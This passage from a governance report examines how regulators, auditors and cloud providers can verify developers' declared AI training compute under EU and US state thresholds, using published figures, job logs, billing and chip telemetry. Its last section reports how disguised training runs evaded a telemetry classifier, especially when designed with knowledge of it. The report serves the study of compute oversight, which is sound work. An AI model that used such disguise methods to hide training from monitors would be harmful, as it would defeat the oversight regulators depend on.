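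A standard method for reporting energy would help, but it doesn't seem to be a priority for the Commission. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had prioritised the review of the compute threshold for the year and "de-prioritised" energy reporting. It was unclear whether it might still act on energy reporting in 2026.

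### Two published cases

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to attempt a concordance check. Meta published enough for Llama 3.1 405B, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and in the model card, a short data sheet released with the model. DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V3, on which it later built R1, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Meta used H100s. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower connections between chips but the same peak speeds at 16 bits (989 trillion FLOP/s) and 8 bits (about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s).

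| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Architecture-based estimate (6 × P × D) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Declared chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours at full 8-bit peak | – | 2.0 × 10^25 |
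| Implied utilisation, 16-bit peak | 35% | 33% |
| Implied utilisation, 8-bit peak | – | 17% |

#### Llama 3.1 405B

The figures for Llama are consistent with each other. A total of 30.84 million chip-hours on 16,384 chips is a run of 78 days, which is normal for a model of this size. The implied utilisation of 35% is a little lower than the 38–43% that Meta reports, probably because Meta's figure covers the cluster only while it was training, whereas the total hours may also include interruptions. Meta reports 41% utilisation for most of the run on 16,384 chips and effective training time above 90%, and 90% of 41% is 37%. The more detailed architecture-based estimate from Erben and colleagues, 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, also implies 37% utilisation.

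This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta calculated its utilisation from the tokens processed. Meta's model card also gives emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the model, but this figure is not an independent check, because Meta derived it from the chip-hours and the chips' peak power. A regulator that worked backwards from the emissions would only recover the 30.84 million hours.

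Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters, because Meta released the model and anyone who downloads it can count all 405 billion. For the number of tokens, they have only Meta's statement. Erben and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the documentation they want from developers, but note that it lacks complete information on the training data and a specific timeline.

These doubts hardly matter for the European threshold. The model would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if Meta had overstated its compute almost fourfold, and a developer has little reason to overstate compute when a higher figure brings extra duties.

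#### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's figures are also consistent. The 2.788 million chip-hours it reports would take 57 days on its 2,048 chips. DeepSeek attributes 2.664 million of those chip-hours to pre-training, 119,000 to training on longer texts and 5,000 to post-training. The architecture-based estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is a third of the European threshold.

The hardware-based estimate is harder to interpret because DeepSeek mixed number formats. It ran most of the large multiplications at 8 bits and kept more sensitive operations, including those that compare tokens, at higher precision. The correct peak speed therefore lies between the two peak speeds on the data sheet. When the same chips run work in different formats, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the smallest format, though this may overestimate compute.

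That choice affects what a regulator can prove from the chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak, they give 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP even at an impossible 100% utilisation, so the run must have been below 10^25. At the 8-bit peak, the upper limit is 2.0 × 10^25, so the regulator would also need evidence that utilisation stayed below about 50%. It very likely did, since the declared parameters and tokens imply 17%, but 50% is within the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal, and 17% is slightly below it. Slow connections between H800s might explain the low figure, because a mixture-of-experts model has to send a lot of data between chips.

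DeepSeek also released its parameters, so anyone can inspect the architecture and confirm that about 37 billion parameters are active for each token. No outsider can confirm the 14.8 trillion tokens or the chip-hours. The report says its costs cover only the official training, not earlier research or experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

### The argument over DeepSeek's hardware

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour and got $5.576 million. Many commentators took this for the full cost of developing the model. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis disputed this in *DeepSeek Debates* in January 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s, H100s and the slower H20s, and that total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion.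 DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these estimates. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it acknowledged that it had also used older A100s to prepare experiments with a smaller model.

These numbers don't contradict each other, because one is a rental price for a single run and the other is the cost of a company's whole fleet, which can also serve users, test ideas and train other models. The large fleet isn't evidence that DeepSeek understated the compute for V3. But the company may have had enough hardware to do much more than it declared, and a regulator can't rule out from the declaration alone that it did.

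DeepSeek would have needed to leave out 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP of compute that counts for V3's total to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the declared run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s. At the efficiency of the declared run, a cluster that size could have done the extra work in about 24 days.

An internal R1 model wrote reasoning examples for V3's post-training, and the European guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward the cumulative total. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours may not include this work, but the amount was probably far too small to matter. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to write one token, so using 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP would mean writing about 90 trillion tokens. The whole fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples, so DeepSeek would have had to write about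 60 million tokens for each example it kept.

So if DeepSeek reported its main run honestly, the published figures make it likely that V3 was below the European threshold, but they can't rule out a second run.

### What the 30% margin leaves open

Under the European Commission's 30% standard, a developer that reports R is saying that, in its best judgement, the true total lies between 0.7R and 1.3R. Whether that settles the 10^25 test depends on R:

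- Below 10^25 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, even the top of the range is under the threshold.
- Above 10^25 / 0.7, or about 1.43 × 10^25, even the bottom of the range is over it.
- Between those values, the true total could be on either side.

A developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP may thus have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. It can follow the guidelines, report a figure below the 10^25 threshold, and still have a model above it. The margin applies only to the accuracy of the estimate, so the law still presumes systemic risk above 10^25.

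Both published cases fall outside the undecided range. With a 30% margin, Llama's total would be between 2.7 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3's between 2.3 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24. For models like these, false or missing inputs matter much more than an imprecise calculation.

The Commission justifies the margin by the difficulty of estimating compute precisely, for example before training is complete. That is a good reason to be lenient with a forecast, but a weaker one after the run, when the developer has its final chip-hours and token counts. Some items, such as data bought from a supplier, may still be uncertain then. The guidelines don't set a tighter margin for finished models.

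The regulator also cannot easily tell whether a developer has met the standard. The developer makes that judgement itself, and honest estimates can differ by more than the standard allows. If one estimate is more than 1.86 times the other, no true value can be within 30% of both, since 1.3 / 0.7 is 1.86. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.9 would therefore pass the concordance check even though at least one of them must be off by more than 30%. For a closer check, the regulator can best use the documentation of methods, assumptions and uncertainties that the Commission expects from every developer. With it, the regulator can at least ask why a developer near the threshold chose 35% utilisation and not 40%.

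### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can obtain a developer's records in several ways.

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and provide it on request, whether or not the model has crossed 10^25 FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, this documentation includes the computing resources used for training, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and energy use. Those are most of the inputs for a concordance check.

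According to the Commission's guidelines, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide this documentation, under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. For a model near the threshold, the exemption may then depend on the compute figure that the documentation should support. A developer that believes its model is at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could conclude that it doesn't need to prepare the file.

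Article 91 partly closes this gap by letting the Commission demand additional information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. A developer that ignores a request, or answers it incorrectly or misleadingly, can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a false answer can lead to a fine only if someone detects it. The request also goes to the developer, and Article 91 doesn't let the Commission demand the cloud provider's copy of the same records.

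If the answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the kinds of access it may request:

- programming interfaces and internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure used for hosting the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction.

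Hosting infrastructure means the machines that run the model, and the list doesn't include the clusters that trained it. But the list is open-ended. Access "may include but is not limited to" every level that the developer grants its own employees, some of whom can presumably read training logs. The Commission could argue that it needs those logs to determine whether the developer should have notified it.

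A developer could reasonably reply that Article 92 concerns access to a model, and that the regulation requires developers to open up only the elements of that model. A training cluster isn't obviously one of those elements, and it may be working on something else by the time of an evaluation. Until a court or a case settles the point, it would be unwise to assume the Commission can inspect a training cluster under this power.

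The access on the list would help verify part of a compute claim. An expert could count the parameters from the weights and use the source code to determine how many of them each token uses. That would verify P in the architecture-based formula. The number of tokens, D, leaves no direct trace in the finished model, so a developer could fraudulently understate D more easily than P.

The Commission can use these powers without opening formal proceedings, but it has fewer powers over general-purpose models than over AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive control. For those systems, officials can inspect a developer's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq, which describes no equivalent power for general-purpose models. The Commission therefore checks a training run mainly through documents and remote access.

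### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for those summaries and for an explanation of how the companies comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents,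 l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman named the same two main subjects on 1 September. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

None of these accounts mentions training compute as a subject, though the questions may have covered it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and that developers of models that do received additional questions about their safety duties. To decide who should get those questions, the Office must have had some view of which models were above the threshold. This does not show that it has compared any developer's chip-hours with its token count.

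The AI Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. This could be more useful for checking compute claims than another round of questions. In the earlier example, the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and declared 6 trillion. Its file is consistent, but the engineers who ran the training would know that it was false.

### What American states can demand

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report their training compute to the state, so each company works out for itself whether the law applies. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers.

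New York's amended RAISE Act adds a specialised supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office that deals with the same few companies every year could learn to judge a compute figure more easily than an attorney general's staff, who see one case at a time.

State authorities can also obtain the underlying records through investigative powers that predate AI laws. The attorneys general of California and New York can subpoena documents and testimony when they investigate suspected violations. In Illinois, the Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general demand sworn statements and examine a company's records if she suspects deceptive business practices, which could include a false public claim about a model.

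A state subpoena can, in principle, reach a third party such as a cloud provider, whereas an Article 91 request goes only to the developer, so the states may be better placed than the Commission to compare a developer's account with someone else's. But a developer that decides it is below California's threshold has no compute declaration to file, so the attorney general would need some other reason to open an investigation.

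## What can an auditor add from logs inside the company?

An auditor inside the company can compare a declaration with the records engineers made during the work. In the earlier example of a false but consistent declaration, a developer reported 5.1 million chip-hours instead of 12.6 million. The company's job records would still show the other 7.5 million, unless someone had altered them. That is a real risk, because administrators can usually edit or delete logs that aren't tamper-resistant.

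### The records and their weaknesses

Engineers keep most of these records to run the cluster and fix problems. How long the records last depends largely on each company's settings, so the periods below are only typical.

| Record | What it shows | How long it lasts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler entries | Who ran a job, on how many chips, from when to when | Often years, because entries are small | Job names can be meaningless, and reserved chips can stand idle |
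| Training configurations | Model size, number format, recomputation settings | Usually as long as the code | Engineers can change settings after a job starts |
| Token counts | Text processed at each step | As long as the training log | A count can restart after a crash or leave out repeats |
| Saved model versions | Parameters at points during training, and often which version came from which | Years for the final version, days or weeks for most others | A renamed copy can hide where a model came from |
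| Chip performance counters | How busy parts of each chip were | Days to months in full detail | They include recomputation |
| Experiment trackers | Settings, results and notes for each run | Until someone deletes them | Teams may not register every run |
| Power-meter readings | Electricity used by a rack or building | Years for billing totals, less for detailed readings | One meter can cover many jobs, plus cooling |

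Logging programs differ widely in how long they keep records by default. Slurm, a common job scheduler, keeps job entries in its accounting database indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. Prometheus, which many companies use to collect readings from machines, deletes those readings after 15 days unless the operator chooses another period. An auditor who arrives a year after a training run may therefore find every job entry but none of the chip readings.

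Companies delete saved versions of a model because they are large. If the values needed to resume training take up 12 bytes per parameter, one saved version of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes.

### An audit of one declaration

The developer in the earlier example used 16.0 × 10^24 FLOP in all, of which 10.5 × 10^24 counts under the European guidelines. It declares 9.15 × 10^24, just below the threshold, because it left out the compute spent on synthetic samples it discarded. Suppose it did all the work on its own cluster of 5,000 H100s over 120 days, and the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in every job.

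The auditor first fixes the definition. Under the European guidelines, it covers the generation jobs as well as the training jobs.

Next, the auditor lists every job in the period. The list should come from the scheduler, because the developer's own list of training runs could leave some out. The period should begin well before the official start of training, because the team may have been generating data before then.

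The auditor then assigns each job to a model, or to none. Here is the result:

| Use of the cluster | Million chip-hours |
|---|---:|
| Pre-training and post-training, with recomputation | 7.72 |
| Synthetic data, kept and discarded | 1.05 |
| Evaluations | 0.35 |
| Failed experiments | 2.11 |
| Answering users | 1.20 |
| Jobs nobody can identify | 0.80 |
| Idle or under repair | 1.17 |
| **Total** | **14.40** |

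To test these entries, the auditor recalculates the compute for a sample of jobs that includes the largest and some chosen at random. For a training job, the configuration gives the parameter count (P) and the log gives the token count (D), so the estimated compute, 6 × P × D, should be consistent with the chip-hours. The auditor can also restart training from a saved version and run a few hundred steps on the same number of chips to check whether the logged speed was possible. The resulting parameters should be close to those in the original run, though rounding differences usually prevent an exact match.

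Finally, the auditor compares the total chip-hours with the cluster's capacity. Over 120 days, 5,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours, which matches the table. Purchase records should confirm the 5,000 chips, and the company's payments should show whether it also rented machines elsewhere. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, the cluster draws at most 6.5 megawatts, or about 8.5 with another 30% for cooling and losses. A meter reading of 12 megawatts would suggest that the inventory omits some machines. A normal reading is weaker evidence, because unlisted machines could be in another building.

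The auditor finds that the declaration leaves out the discarded samples. Adding them raises the total to 10.5 × 10^24, above the European threshold. The unidentified jobs could account for another 1.14 × 10^24, which could have taken the model over the threshold even if the developer had been right about the discarded samples.

### Why chip counters give a higher figure

Chip counters record an operation whether or not it counts under the law. If the developer recalculates all the intermediate results, the counters show 8P operations per token, while the architecture-based estimate is only 6P.

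In the example, the training passes took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and recomputation took 2.0 × 10^24, so the counters indicate a total of 11.0 × 10^24. An auditor with only that total wouldn't know how much to subtract for recomputation. The training passes could have taken as little as 8.25 × 10^24, if the developer recomputed everything, or the full 11.0 × 10^24, if it recomputed nothing. Adding 1.5 × 10^24 for the synthetic data gives a range of 9.75 to 12.5 × 10^24, which includes the threshold. The training configuration narrows the range by showing which results the developer recomputed, and a detailed trace of one training step can confirm this.

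The same problem affects utilisation. The chips worked at 40% of peak speed, but utilisation calculated from the tokens they processed is only about 33%, because the rest of the work was recomputation. Both figures are correct, so the auditor has to know which one the developer used. Counters also register minor operations such as normalisation, which Erben and colleagues would leave out of the estimate because they add little.

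Some readings don't measure arithmetic. The "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time in which a chip was running any program. It can reach 100% while most of the chip's arithmetic units are waiting for data.

### Why complete logs still require judgement

A log can show that a job ran, but not always whether its compute should be counted. Suppose a training run goes wrong and engineers return to a version saved a week earlier. The scheduler log may still show one continuous job. Erben and colleagues would exclude the lost week as a discarded branch. The Commission excludes failed experiments, but it's debatable whether a week of the main training run was an experiment.

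The correct classification of a job can also change after the audit. If a team abandons a synthetic dataset in March, the auditor may reasonably classify the jobs that generated it as a failed experiment, but those jobs count after all if the team uses the data for an update in September.

Compute is even harder to attribute when models share work. If one job generates private data for two models, a strict reading of the Commission's general rule would add the job's full compute to both totals, since the data contributed to both. A developer might prefer to split it between them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that current frameworks don't adequately address how to attribute compute when several models interact in training.

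Two competent auditors could therefore reach different totals from the same logs. Reporting a range and explaining which decisions produce it would be more useful than reporting a single total. In the example, the range runs from 9.15 × 10^24, if every doubtful job is resolved in the developer's favor, to 11.64 × 10^24, if the discarded samples and the unidentified jobs all count. This range does not account for any dispute over the failed experiments.

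### How much assurance an audit gives

Auditing standards distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, auditors gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that a declared total is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and testing whether the figures are plausible, and state only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. American accountants call the first an examination and the second a review.

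For a compute declaration, limited assurance might involve a concordance check and some interviews. Reasonable assurance would require an audit like the one above, plus tests of who can change the logs. Either level could miss a false declaration, especially if managers and engineers work together to deceive the auditor.

An error is material if it could change a reader's decision, so whether an error in declared compute is material depends on how close the declared figure is to the threshold. A developer that declares 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP could understate its compute by 2.0 × 10^24 and still be below the 10^25 threshold. If it declares 9.15 × 10^24, an understatement of 0.9 × 10^24 would put the true figure above the threshold. The same 0.8 million unidentified chip-hours would be tolerable in the first case, but in the second they would prevent the auditor from giving reasonable assurance that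 the model was below the threshold.

Auditors also need criteria to check the declaration against. The Commission's guidelines provide most of them for Europe. Under the American laws, an auditor would have to decide whether to count recomputation and synthetic data, and state that decision in the report.

### What the new laws and agreements cover

Several American laws and voluntary agreements now provide for outside audits of AI companies, but none of their published terms explicitly requires an auditor to check a compute figure. The laws are Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Illinois General Assembly) and two new California laws, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) and *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026).

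| Arrangement | Compute figures | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Not a listed audit item | Developer | Public and state authorities, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | Not mentioned, but arguably within the definition of an audit | Left open; the audited company may pay | Audited company |
| California SB 813 | Not mentioned | Left open; the assessed company may pay | No rule for individual assessments |
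| White House accord | Not mentioned in press accounts | Company chooses a partner; payment unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Not named | Anthropic picks; it pays Accenture, while nonprofits would use their own funds | Depends on the evaluator's level of access |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Terms not yet announced | OpenAI picks; payment not announced | Not announced |

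#### Illinois

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which covers the developer's safety framework and its reports on new models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as covering the framework requirements. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations is in a separate definitions section.

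An auditor could still have a reason to ask about compute. The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, and an auditor can't tell whether the developer has included all of them without knowing how much compute went into the models it left out. The act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could respond that the definitions are outside the section under audit.

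The larger gap is that developers who decide they are below the threshold don't have to hire an auditor. An audit might reveal that a large developer left a second model off its list, but not that a company wrongly left off its only one.

The access conditions suit a document review better than a log audit. A developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor would probably have to use the company's own computers to reconcile millions of job records. The act also sets no retention period for training logs, although the developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

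The developer must publish the report with redactions within 30 days and send the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the developer redacted chip-hours or model size as trade secrets, the state would receive the auditor's conclusion without the figures behind it.

#### California

Neither of the two Californian laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, requires anyone to undergo an audit. Under AB 1405, only auditors on a state register may, from 2029, assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. These could include a system for counting training compute, because a developer needs one to know whether SB 53 applies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said an early version of AB 1405 did not prescribe how auditors should work. The final text contains more rules,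 including a ban on auditors evaluating their own work.

Two requirements would help with a compute audit. The report must disclose "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access", so a registered auditor would have to mention the unidentified jobs if they could affect the result. Auditors must also keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, which could preserve extracts from logs that the developer later deletes. Accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by following their profession's attestation standards, which include the two levels of assurance. But the report goes to the company, and CalMatters' text does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

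SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework. A state agency must set the designation criteria by 2028, with help from working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could propose a common method for auditing compute, but the law doesn't direct them to. The designated organizations will report annually to the state on their methods, but not on their findings at each company.

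#### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it.

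Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has gone further by giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions. Those topics don't include training compute, and Anthropic didn't say in the announcement, as reported, whether METR can read the cluster's job records.

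Reports differ on how Anthropic restricts METR's use of model architecture information, which would matter for a compute audit. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that model architecture is off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists certain architecture details among the subjects that Anthropic can redact from publications. If NDTV is right, METR couldn't make its own architecture-based estimate of compute, but if CNA is right, it might be able to make one without being able to publish the inputs.

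Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

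Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates.

OpenAI has promised embedded evaluators too and said in October that it was finalising contracts. That month it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would seriously hinder a compute audit, because the engineer who ran an unidentified job is often the only person who can explain it.

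## What can a cloud provider check from billing and usage data?

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps a second set of records that the developer's administrators can't edit. In the earlier example of a false but consistent declaration, the developer declared 5.1 million H100-hours, but a cloud provider would have billed it for 12.6 million. The developer could still say that the other 7.5 million hours went into experiments or answering users, and an invoice alone can't disprove that.

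### What the cloud provider sees

Cloud providers collect data on their customers to bill them, keep machines running and catch fraud. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six companies to find out which of this data could help verify compute.

| Record | Use in checking a compute claim | Does the cloud provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
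|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Who is renting | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Upper limit on compute | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Network layout and traffic between machines | Which machines could have worked on one model | Usually | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Power draw | How hard the machines worked | Usually | Partly, at a high cost |
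| Activity of chip cores and memory | Utilisation and type of work | Sometimes | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Operations counted by number format | Direct measure of operations | Rarely | Partly, at a moderate cost |
| Code, training data, model settings | What the customer trained | No | – |

Cloud providers generally don't look at a customer's code or data without permission, unless doing so is necessary to keep the cluster running or required by law. They can check billing and usage records without looking at either.

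Network data can help show which machines trained a model together. If two groups of rented machines have no fast connection between them, they probably didn't train the same model, so a checker can assess each group separately. Cloud providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere took part in the training.

How much a cloud provider can see inside each machine depends on the type of rental. Often the provider's own software runs underneath the customer's and can read the chips' counters. On a "bare-metal" server, the customer runs all the software, so the provider relies mainly on hours, power and network traffic.

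### One invoice, step by step

Take the developer from the audit example, which used 5,000 H100s for 120 days, and suppose that it rented them. The invoice lists 14.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $26 million at $1.80 an hour. The cloud provider can calculate an upper bound from the hours:

- 14.4 million hours × 3,600 = 5.18 × 10^10 chip-seconds;
- at the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, that makes 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP;
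- at an assumed utilisation of 40%, about 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer's total under the European guidelines was 1.05 × 10^25. The upper bound is almost five times as high, and the estimate at 40% is almost twice as high even though 40% is the correct utilisation. This table shows where the difference comes from:

| Step | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---:|
| Billed hours at full peak speed | 51.3 |
| Billed hours at 40% utilisation | 20.5 |
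| Idle chips and repairs | −1.7 |
| Answers to users | −1.7 |
| Failed experiments | −3.0 |
| Evaluations | −0.5 |
| Jobs nobody can identify | −1.1 |
| Recomputation | −2.0 |
| **EU cumulative count** | **10.5** |

The cloud provider can't make these deductions from the invoice, because an hour of pre-training costs the same as an hour of answering users. A customer with reserved chips also pays for idle hours. Heim and colleagues therefore describe the total as a compute budget, which the customer could use for one large training run, several small ones or a service for users.

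Readings from the chips can replace the assumed utilisation. In the example, they would remove the idle time and bring the estimate down to about 18.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still an upper bound. Power draw is a rougher substitute for utilisation because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work, so the cloud provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip.

An upper bound is most useful for ruling out small customers. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 needs 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, so a customer who used fewer H100 hours cannot have reached it on those machines. If the customer may have used 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to 1.4 million hours.

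The 14.4 million hours on the invoice can't show whether the developer crossed a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But it's not realistic that these chips reached California's threshold of 10^26, because they would have had to run 8-bit operations at more than 97% of their peak speed for 120 days. This bound covers everything the chips did, so it holds whether or not California counts recomputation and synthetic data. It doesn't cover work on other machines or the compute used to train a model that the developer started from.

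The cloud provider also needs to use the right peak speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Those figures imply a peak of about 630 trillion FLOP/s per chip. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same run would need about 38,000 chips for the same time and utilisation.

### Telling training from other work

To estimate training compute from a compute budget, the cloud provider has to work out what the chips were doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI.

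Early results were promising but came from controlled conditions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. They warn that researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

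Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a method that cloud providers could run all the time, using telemetry (automatic readings from chips). Their program collects nine readings every second: chip and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the machine. Nvidia chips already produce these readings, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the work. A classifier made of 400 decision trees then uses 30 seconds of these readings to classify whether the chip is training a model.

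The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip two years newer than the H100. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

They did this in five rounds, each time devising new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. They also held back one family of disguises at a time to test whether the classifier could recognise training hidden by a kind of disguise that wasn't in its examples.

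| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---:|
| Nearly all runs together | 98.2% |
| Undisguised runs on a chip model new to the classifier | Above 99% |
| Disguises new to the classifier, on average | 95.2% |
| New disguises spread over several chips | At least 99.6% |
| New disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The paper presents 98.2% as the result for undisguised work, but the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include most of the disguised ones. Detection was weakest when the evader could study the classifier. Some disguises made this way escaped an earlier version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. Retraining on the same disguises raised detection to 100%, but this helps only after someone has discovered them.

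Rahman and Tajdari argue that the monitor has a physical advantage, because training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. But a cloud provider sees only the power draw, not the number of tokens a customer processed, and a chip that trains slowly can draw as much power as one that runs inference quickly. The energy difference therefore limits how much training a customer can hide, but doesn't guarantee that the provider will notice it.

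The experiments were also small. No run used more than eight chips, and the runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months, which gives the classifier far more data but may also produce patterns that the experiments didn't include.

False alarms matter more at that scale. The classifier labeled 3.06% of the half-minute windows that contained no training as training. At that rate, a chip used only for inference would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Averaging over several days should remove random errors, but it wouldn't help if the classifier consistently mislabeled one kind of work.

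According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, distinguishes families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy. Its much more detailed counters make the work take at least 13 times as long, so a cloud provider couldn't use it continuously. Monfared and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of training in timing and memory behaviour that remain informative when the operator may have tampered with the machine.

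Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can tamper with the readings. That is reasonable when the cloud provider controls the software that the customer's software runs on. On a bare-metal server, or in a data centre that the developer owns, the chips themselves would have to sign their measurements.

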